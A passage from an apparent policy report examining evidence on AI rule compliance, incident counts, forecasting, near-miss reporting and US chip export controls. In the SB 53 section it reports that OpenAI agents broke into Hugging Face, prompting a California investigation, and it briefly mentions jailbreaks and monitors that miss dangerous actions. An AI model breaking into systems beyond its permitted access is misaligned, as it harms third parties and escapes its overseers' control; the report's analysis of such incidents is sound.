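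If the city had published a compliance rate from its own review, it would have been 31 out of 32, or 97%. The rate could be below half by the Comptroller's count, depending on how many companies the 17 potential violations involved. The difference comes entirely from how thoroughly the inspectors checked. Neither rate would apply to employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers already knew had posted audits, which left out employers that had posted nothing.

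The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants and better reviews of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found.

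Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, concluding that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, much of the problem comes from how the city has chosen to enforce the law, and the city could fix that part without new legislation.

There are some signs that enforcement of Local Law 144 may get tougher. In May 2026 a City Council member introduced a bill to create an office for AI complaints within the department. By November the department had more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them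 to list their automated hiring tools. As recently as August, though, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The tougher approach so far consists of staffing and stated priorities, and no published study has measured whether more employers now comply with the law.

### Governments' own compliance

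Public agencies have had similar trouble following rules about their own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit that faulted New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city answered that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become more open or were just using more AI.

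The most detailed study of this kind, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), covers the US federal government. It identified 45 separate requirements, such as publishing a document or reviewing a policy, in two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that officials had carried out these requirements, and could verify fewer than 40% of them.

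The 2019 order required agencies to explain how they planned to regulate AI in their fields, but around 88% of the agencies probably subject to this requirement had not published a plan. The 2020 order required agencies to list their own uses of AI. Roughly half or more had published no list, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

Agencies may have acted without saying so publicly, so officials didn't necessarily ignore a requirement that the researchers couldn't verify. This objection has less force than it would for a private company, because many of the requirements were duties to publish something. An agency that wrote its plan but didn't publish it still failed to comply with the order.

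Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and to vague instructions. It was often unclear which agencies had to comply. When an agency published no list, readers could not tell whether it used no AI or had ignored the order, which is another case of null compliance, here within the government. They recommend that future orders specify which agencies they cover and how the public should interpret a missing response. The second recommendation would take almost no effort, since an agency with no AI could be told to publish a page stating that.

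Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* later examined whether agencies had met newer duties to appoint chief AI officers and issue plans for managing AI. An agency could do both without changing how it treats anyone affected by its software. The duties have also changed over time. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a 2024 federal memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both. An agency that then stopped notifying people would still have complied with the new memorandum, so compliance rates from before and after the change measure different things.

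### The 2023 White House pledges

Pledges are harder to evaluate than laws because companies usually write them in general terms and nobody has the job of checking them. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

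In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the pledge. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found no relevant document.

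The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

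The 17% score shows that outsiders had no way to check the promise to protect model weights, which is a weakness in the pledge. It doesn't show that companies left their weights unprotected. A sensible company might not want to describe its defences in public, and the signatories had not promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting. Some also had little to protect, since they mostly used models built by others.

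The scores could also be too high. The researchers relied only on what companies said about themselves, and some indicators are very easy to satisfy with a public statement. One is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A company could satisfy it with a blog post about how much it values these teams, even if it overruled them whenever they wanted to delay a product.

It is even less clear what the pledge required of each company. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that never released such a model could say that the pledge required nothing of it. Wang and colleagues scored the companies' conduct generally. That is a reasonable way to judge whether they acted in the spirit of the pledge, but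 a lawyer judging whether they complied with its terms would probably have started with which models it covered.

Even an accurate score of 83% would not show that the pledge changed anything. The leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous behaviour and publishing safety research before they went to the White House. The researchers used a language model to help find evidence and asked it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so some of the actions that earned points may predate the pledge. Companies that were already more careful may also have signed sooner, which would explain why early signatories scored higher even if the pledge had no effect.

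To estimate the pledge's effect, someone would need to score the same companies on the same indicators before July 2023, and ideally also score similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues propose a more modest step, in which each company would publish, six months after a pledge, what it had done about each commitment and what it had changed because of the pledge. Companies might exaggerate, but others would at least have specific claims to check.

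### The 2026 White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside auditors, which the 2023 pledge lacked, but its commitments are again voluntary. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

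The companies are thus supposed to have auditors a month before the standards that those auditors might be expected to apply are due. This timing matters less than what the auditors can see and whom they tell. New York's auditors often could not get the data they needed, and some of their clients kept the results private. An auditor who can inspect a developer's test records and publish the findings would provide much better evidence than Wang and colleagues could find on company websites. If auditors instead review documents chosen by the developer and report only to its board, the public would know little more than it did in 2023.

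### The newest rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53 is legally binding, but by December 2026 it had been in effect for less than a year, and there was little evidence on compliance. The large developers have published safety frameworks, but Zhu found that they often revise them without identifying what changed, so outsiders may not know what a company currently promises or whether it is keeping those promises.

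California has shown it is willing to investigate. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation, and in late September 2026 served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 15 November the attorney general sued OpenAI. The office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

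A court has yet to rule on these allegations. A victory for the state would not necessarily show much about compliance with SB 53, because a company can mislead the public without breaking that law. Pho reported that the state said the hack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and anyone can check whether they have. But they must give most of their technical documentation only to the authorities, on request, so outsiders depend on the EU's AI Office to find out whether it is adequate. The Act as adopted did not let the European Commission fine these developers until August 2026. By December 2026, the Commission had therefore had that power for about four months at most, too short a time for a lack of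 fines to mean much.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all signed and have published theirs. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This second promise is far more important, but outsiders can rarely test whether companies keep it. If a company never cancels a model, the risks of its models may always have stayed within the limits, or the company may have raised or ignored the limits.

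### Is SB 53 enforceable without outside checks?

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener promoted SB 53, which he wrote, as following a "trust, but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The phrase came from the report of a working group that Governor Newsom had convened. Critics say the law as passed relies much more on trust than on verification. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. The law does not require developers to let an independent auditor check whether they follow their own frameworks.

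Defenders of SB 53 can argue that it makes large developers answerable in court for keeping their safety promises, even if developers choose what to promise. A company that broke its earlier pledges to the White House or the Seoul summit risked only some bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for ignoring its own framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state need not rely entirely on what executives disclose.

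The law also avoids some of the trouble New York had. It covers a handful of very large companies, and outsiders can usually work out which ones. If one of them had no framework on its website, journalists would notice within days, and few people would accept that the company had judged itself exempt. Unlike with New York's employers, a missing document is therefore good evidence that a company has violated the duty to publish.

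The critics have the stronger argument about the duty to *follow* the framework. Suppose a company promises to run a certain test before each release, skips it once to meet a deadline, and nothing goes wrong. The attorney general could sue if an employee came forward, but otherwise would have no particular reason to ask about the test. The investigation of OpenAI began after the press reported a hack of another company. New York's experience suggests that an agency that waits for complaints will miss many violations that don't attract such publicity.

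Singer and colleagues argue that much still depends on how California puts the law into practice, and that its choices will matter outside the state. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that rely on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California could, for example, compare each company's framework with its published test results and ask about any gaps. That would still miss a skipped test that the company left out of its reports. To find one, an outsider would have to see the company's internal records before anything went wrong.

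## Has any AI policy been shown to reduce harm?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no convincing evidence that a law written for AI has reduced the harm it targets. Compliance alone wouldn't show this, because a company can follow every rule and still cause as much harm as before. The clearest success by a government is much narrower. In 2023 California suspended a robotaxi company's permits, and the company's collisions almost stopped because its cars were off the road. To judge other policies, people tend to look first at the number of reported AI incidents, which is hard to interpret.

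### What a count of incidents measures

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors compile largely from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A count like this depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

All three can change at once, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
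|---|---|---|
| Hours of use (millions) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful incidents per million hours | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 |

Reports tripled and actual incidents rose by half, but each hour of use became half as dangerous. A law meant to make the product safer may have worked, even though more people were harmed in total. To see this, an evaluator needs to divide incidents by a measure of use, such as hours or miles, and roughly estimate how many incidents go unreported.

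Most incidents probably go unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI caused it, keeps a record and tells someone else, and the database then picks up the report. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Gradual harms may never appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. A law against that harm could succeed or fail completely without changing the number of recorded incidents.

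Denominators are also hard to find. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile for the most capable AI systems. They had no complete record of incidents, so they averaged the growth of several series, including news reports, lawsuits and the number of accounts Anthropic had banned. But a company that polices its users more strictly will ban more accounts, and so seem to have more incidents. They also had to leave out OpenAI's bulk removal of shared links, which made up over 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues say the data can show only whether incidents and use are growing at similar speeds, not what the incident rate is.

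### The test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a rare exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks real events.

The researchers took 75 self-driving incidents from the database, from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports appeared 170 days after the incident on average, so they dated each incident by when it happened and raised the figures for recent months to allow for reports still to come. They also calculated incidents per mile driven for the four years with mileage data. The number of incidents was roughly flat over those years, while the rate per mile seemed to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. They didn't correct for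 media attention, judging that bursts of coverage after fatal crashes were too short to distort the results.

The database had almost no relation to the state's records. From January 2019 the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they move together exactly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as a harm that is expanding rapidly or one that safeguards are containing. The two sources agreed on the phase 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

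Part of the mismatch comes from the sources covering different events. The database includes Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California, while the state's records include collisions too minor for any newspaper to cover. But anyone using the database to judge California's rules would have the same problem.

Abraham and colleagues then looked at 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after. No change was statistically significant, and only six of the 17 went in the expected direction.

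Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies respond to a crash so quickly that the crash and the response fall within the same six months. A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents to detect an effect. The database averaged about 0.6 a month, or roughly four in six months. A regulation that halved the true rate would have reduced four incidents to two, and a drop that small could easily happen by chance. The result is therefore not evidence that the eight regulatory actions failed.

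The case of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how misleading the database can be. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers, and Cruise stopped operating. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month to the state, and the number fell to almost none. But incidents in the database rose over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to a spike in media coverage.

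Harm from Cruise's cars fell, but the roads did not necessarily become safer. Many of Cruise's passengers would still have travelled, often in cars with human drivers, which also have collisions. An evaluator would have to compare Cruise's collision rate with that of the transport that replaced it.

### Deepfakes

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub as the denominator of their risk measure. They measured popularity by how many users had starred the programs, giving older stars less weight, and adjusted for media attention using Google searches for "deepfake". In their data on 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high on average for the remaining 43 months.

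Both adjustments are debatable. People search for "deepfake" after a shocking deepfake, so correcting for searches may remove some of the harm being measured. The result also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the whole period, but the adjusted risk was near its long-run average because the programs had become so popular. A politician could truthfully say either that deepfake incidents were at a record high or that the risk was back to normal.

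The researchers also compared adjusted risk in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other events. Risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. It did not fall significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules can work when they reach a platform that controls distribution, but that broad frameworks can't reach anonymous users.

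They may be right, but this test provides very little support. In 2020 the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so the TikTok result probably depends on one or two incidents. In the researchers' more detailed analysis, a quieter period began in July 2020, before TikTok's policy changed. The test also found a significant rise in risk after Facebook's contest to build deepfake detectors, which is unlikely to have caused it. Of the two frameworks, the declaration was not binding, and the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes was not due to apply until August 2026.

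Counting posts gives better evidence than counting news stories. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off.

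Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed weekly activity on three other forums until the end of September 2025. They estimated how much deepfake activity there would otherwise have been, using a synthetic control built from other kinds of pornography on the same sites. Activity rose above that estimate on all three forums, and the increases lasted. They conclude that the activity moved elsewhere.

The total may still have fallen, because the study did not compare the increases with the number of posts lost when MrDeepfakes closed. On one forum, the rise began before the House vote, so something else probably contributed to it. The law had also barely started to operate, since platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The study is good evidence that passing the law and losing one large site did not suppress deepfake pornography on other sites, but it can't show whether requiring platforms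 to remove images works.

### Ten years without a catastrophe

For catastrophic risks, better counting doesn't help, because there may be nothing to count. Suppose a law halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of ten years without one is:

without the law: 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

with the law: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The chance of ten quiet years is 90% if the law has halved the risk and 82% if it has had no effect. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the law works (the likelihood ratio). Someone who was 50% confident at the start that the law had halved the risk should be about 53% confident after the ten years. They would need almost 300 quiet years to become 95% confident.

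Ten years without an incident don't show that the risk is low. Even if the annual risk were 26%, ten such years in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so on their own they rule out only annual risks above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A catastrophe would also be fairly weak evidence that the law had failed, though many voters would probably take it as proof. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 18% without the law and 10% with it, so a catastrophe should lower someone's confidence that the law works from 50% to about 34%.

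Such a law could still be valuable. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, reducing its annual chance by one percentage point would save 1,000 lives a year on average. Researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence.

### Asking forecasters

One option is to ask well-informed people how much a policy would change the risk. An example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median experts' answers were:

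| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk, assuming they were in place, but a real law might have loopholes or go unenforced.

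*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures using historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because people in a small field may share the same mistaken assumptions.

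Researchers can't tell from events whether these forecasts are right. By the same arithmetic as before, distinguishing a risk of 0.4% from one of 1.25% with 95% confidence would take about 350 quiet years. They can check how well the same kinds of people do on easier questions, but the results are mixed.

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters also underestimated AI in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that soon, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

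Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating how much AI would help novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted three tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI would complete all three, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate forecasters, though the groups were small. When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the stronger ones released since.

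A forecaster's record on short-term questions may not be a good guide to whether their risk estimates deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by the time of the institute's review, and forecasters' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Also, nobody can score a forecast that is conditional on a policy if the policy is never adopted.

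These forecasts are still the best available summary of what specialists expect a policy to do, and a government choosing between policies has to rely on somebody's expectations. They would be easier to trust if researchers also asked the specialists to predict results that could be checked soon, such as how many test orders for dangerous DNA would get past a new screening rule within a year.

### Simulating policies with language models

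A language model can assess far more policies than a panel of experts could. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) compared policies meant to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in over two billion ways.

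The researchers began with short stories about each harm, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrote each story as if a given set of measures were in force. A model also rated how severe the harm was, and how many people it affected, before and after the rewriting. A search program then looked for combinations of measures that scored well on harm reduction, cost and public support. When only harm counted, it chose about 11 measures on average, some of them illegal or technically impossible, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When all three criteria counted equally, it usually chose one measure, and severity fell by 1.28 points.

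Barnett and colleagues checked the model's ratings by having 109 Americans rate 18 of the stories. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, which shows that the model can predict how ordinary people will rate a story. Nobody compared the ratings with the effects of a real policy, and Barnett and colleagues say explicitly that their study measures perceived harm reduction.

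The larger weakness is in the rewriting, because the model's output at that step determines whether the policy appears to work. If it writes that voters became harder to fool once publishers labelled AI-generated articles, the severity score will fall, whether or not labels have that effect on real voters. The method could help officials find options they had overlooked, which is the use Barnett and colleagues recommend. To test whether it can do more, researchers could simulate policies whose effects are known from good studies and check whether the model ranks them correctly, using only studies that weren't in its training data.

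### Counting near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, perhaps because somebody caught it in time. Near misses are useful to evaluators because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose safeguards stop AI agents from taking a dangerous action 200 times in one year and, after a new rule, 100 times in the next. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance, so an evaluator would quickly know that something had changed.

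Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. Analysts use the reports to find hazards, such as a confusing runway layout, and to warn others. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't reliably show how often problems occur.

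Nuclear regulators also use near misses to estimate risk. When equipment fails at an American nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may estimate how likely the failure was to lead to damage to the reactor's core, given which other safeguards still worked. In simplified form:

expected accidents = number of near misses × chance that each becomes an accident

If nuclear reactors have 200 near misses a year and each near miss has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know in detail how a reactor's safety systems depend on one another. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for AI, but nobody yet understands AI agents well enough to estimate the chance with much confidence. This uncertainty matters because a rule might eliminate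 many minor failures that would never have led to a catastrophe and leave the dangerous ones untouched.

Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency, NIST, to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for AI modelled on NASA's, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. California's SB 53 already requires some reports, but a near-miss system should cover events like the Hugging Face hack, so it would need a lower threshold. Someone also has to act on the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that merely collecting information about incidents does not reduce risk.

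No one seems to have tested whether near misses involving AI predict later disasters. Until someone does, a fall in near misses is weak evidence that a policy has made a catastrophe less likely, though it could be good evidence about more ordinary harms. The count can also mislead, because companies that come to trust the reporting system may report more near misses without having more of them. Automatic logs would avoid that problem, but a monitor that gets worse at spotting dangerous actions will record fewer of them, making the AI look safer. Evaluators could check for this by planting dangerous actions in test runs and measuring how many the monitor catches.

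## Have chip export controls met their aims?

The US export controls on AI chips have probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is much less clear whether they have held back China's military or preserved an American lead in AI. Officials have also changed the rules, and their reasons for them, several times since October 2022.

### What the controls are for

The controls' stated purpose in 2022 was military. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) quotes a broader aim from the US government's trade website, "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". That aim gives officials reason to restrict every Chinese AI company, whether or not it works with the army.

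In 2025 the chips also became a bargaining tool. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this as a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the administration announced the change on 8 December 2025 partly because it feared that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was becoming a real competitor to Nvidia, which would make the controls less effective.

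A year later, senators were again emphasising security. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By then, the administration had spent months licensing such chips for sale to China.

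| Aim | A metric that would fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit China's military | Computing power its armed forces lack because of the controls | The information is secret |
| Keep an American lead | Gaps in computing power and in the quality of AI models | The gaps have other causes too |
| Bargain with China | What China concedes in return for chips | China then gets the chips |

These aims can conflict. If the US government allows H200 sales to China in exchange for a concession, the controls have worked as a bargaining tool but have not kept those chips out of the country.

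### Chips China can buy or make

The number of legal H200 sales is much higher if one counts approvals rather than deliveries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the records, which a House committee released, mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

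AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Critics of the licences could cite the 879,000, and defenders the much smaller number delivered. Kessler, who oversees the bureau that granted the licences, had an interest in the smaller number. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

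China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, Epoch converts both figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. On that measure, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

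The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, also estimated 4% for 2026. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, and called that assumption very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 that year, many of them with foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. The Council's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so much larger, but the public estimates of Huawei's production were apparently far too low.

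Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is also a poor measure of what the controls achieved. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the percentage falls whenever American companies build more data centres, even if nothing changes in China.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The researchers first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, they estimated the number of black-market sellers in China and multiplied it by how much each sold. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

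The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's researchers thought it was probably between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

Other estimates are similar, but they don't provide much independent confirmation. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from that figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's model of the black market also relies heavily on the CNAS method.

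Customs records provide separate evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices can also record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons.

Nvidia has an interest in low estimates of smuggling, because evidence of it leads to demands for tighter rules. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement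 that smugglers had taken the company's advanced AI chips to China.

More smuggling doesn't necessarily mean that the controls are working less well, because without controls there would be no smuggling and China would have more chips. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smugglers then reportedly moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months.

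The black-market price may be more informative than the quantity. In one case in Epoch AI's data, about 2,000 chips originally priced at roughly $50 million resold for $103 million. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay double for chips they could easily get legally, so the controls must have made these chips scarcer in China. A worldwide shortage could explain part of the premium, so an evaluator would want to compare it with the resale premium in a country without controls.

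Penalties are a less useful measure, because a high total could reflect either better enforcement or more smuggling. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China. More than half of that, $252 million, came from a single case about chipmaking equipment.

### Computing power, models and the military

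Even a perfect count of chips in China would miss those that Chinese developers rent abroad. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in foreign data centres, though Scott described this as a way around the controls. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI separately estimated that Chinese customers owned about 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented capacity abroad and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). If the controls moved a Chinese company's computing from Beijing to Malaysia, they would look successful in the customs data but have little effect on the company's models.

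The controls may also have made China's computing power harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners of AI supercomputers may have become more secretive to avoid American scrutiny, especially if they were using smuggled chips. Its database held only 10 to 20% of China's estimated computing power. That share stayed fairly steady, so the researchers don't think the secrecy distorted the trends they found.

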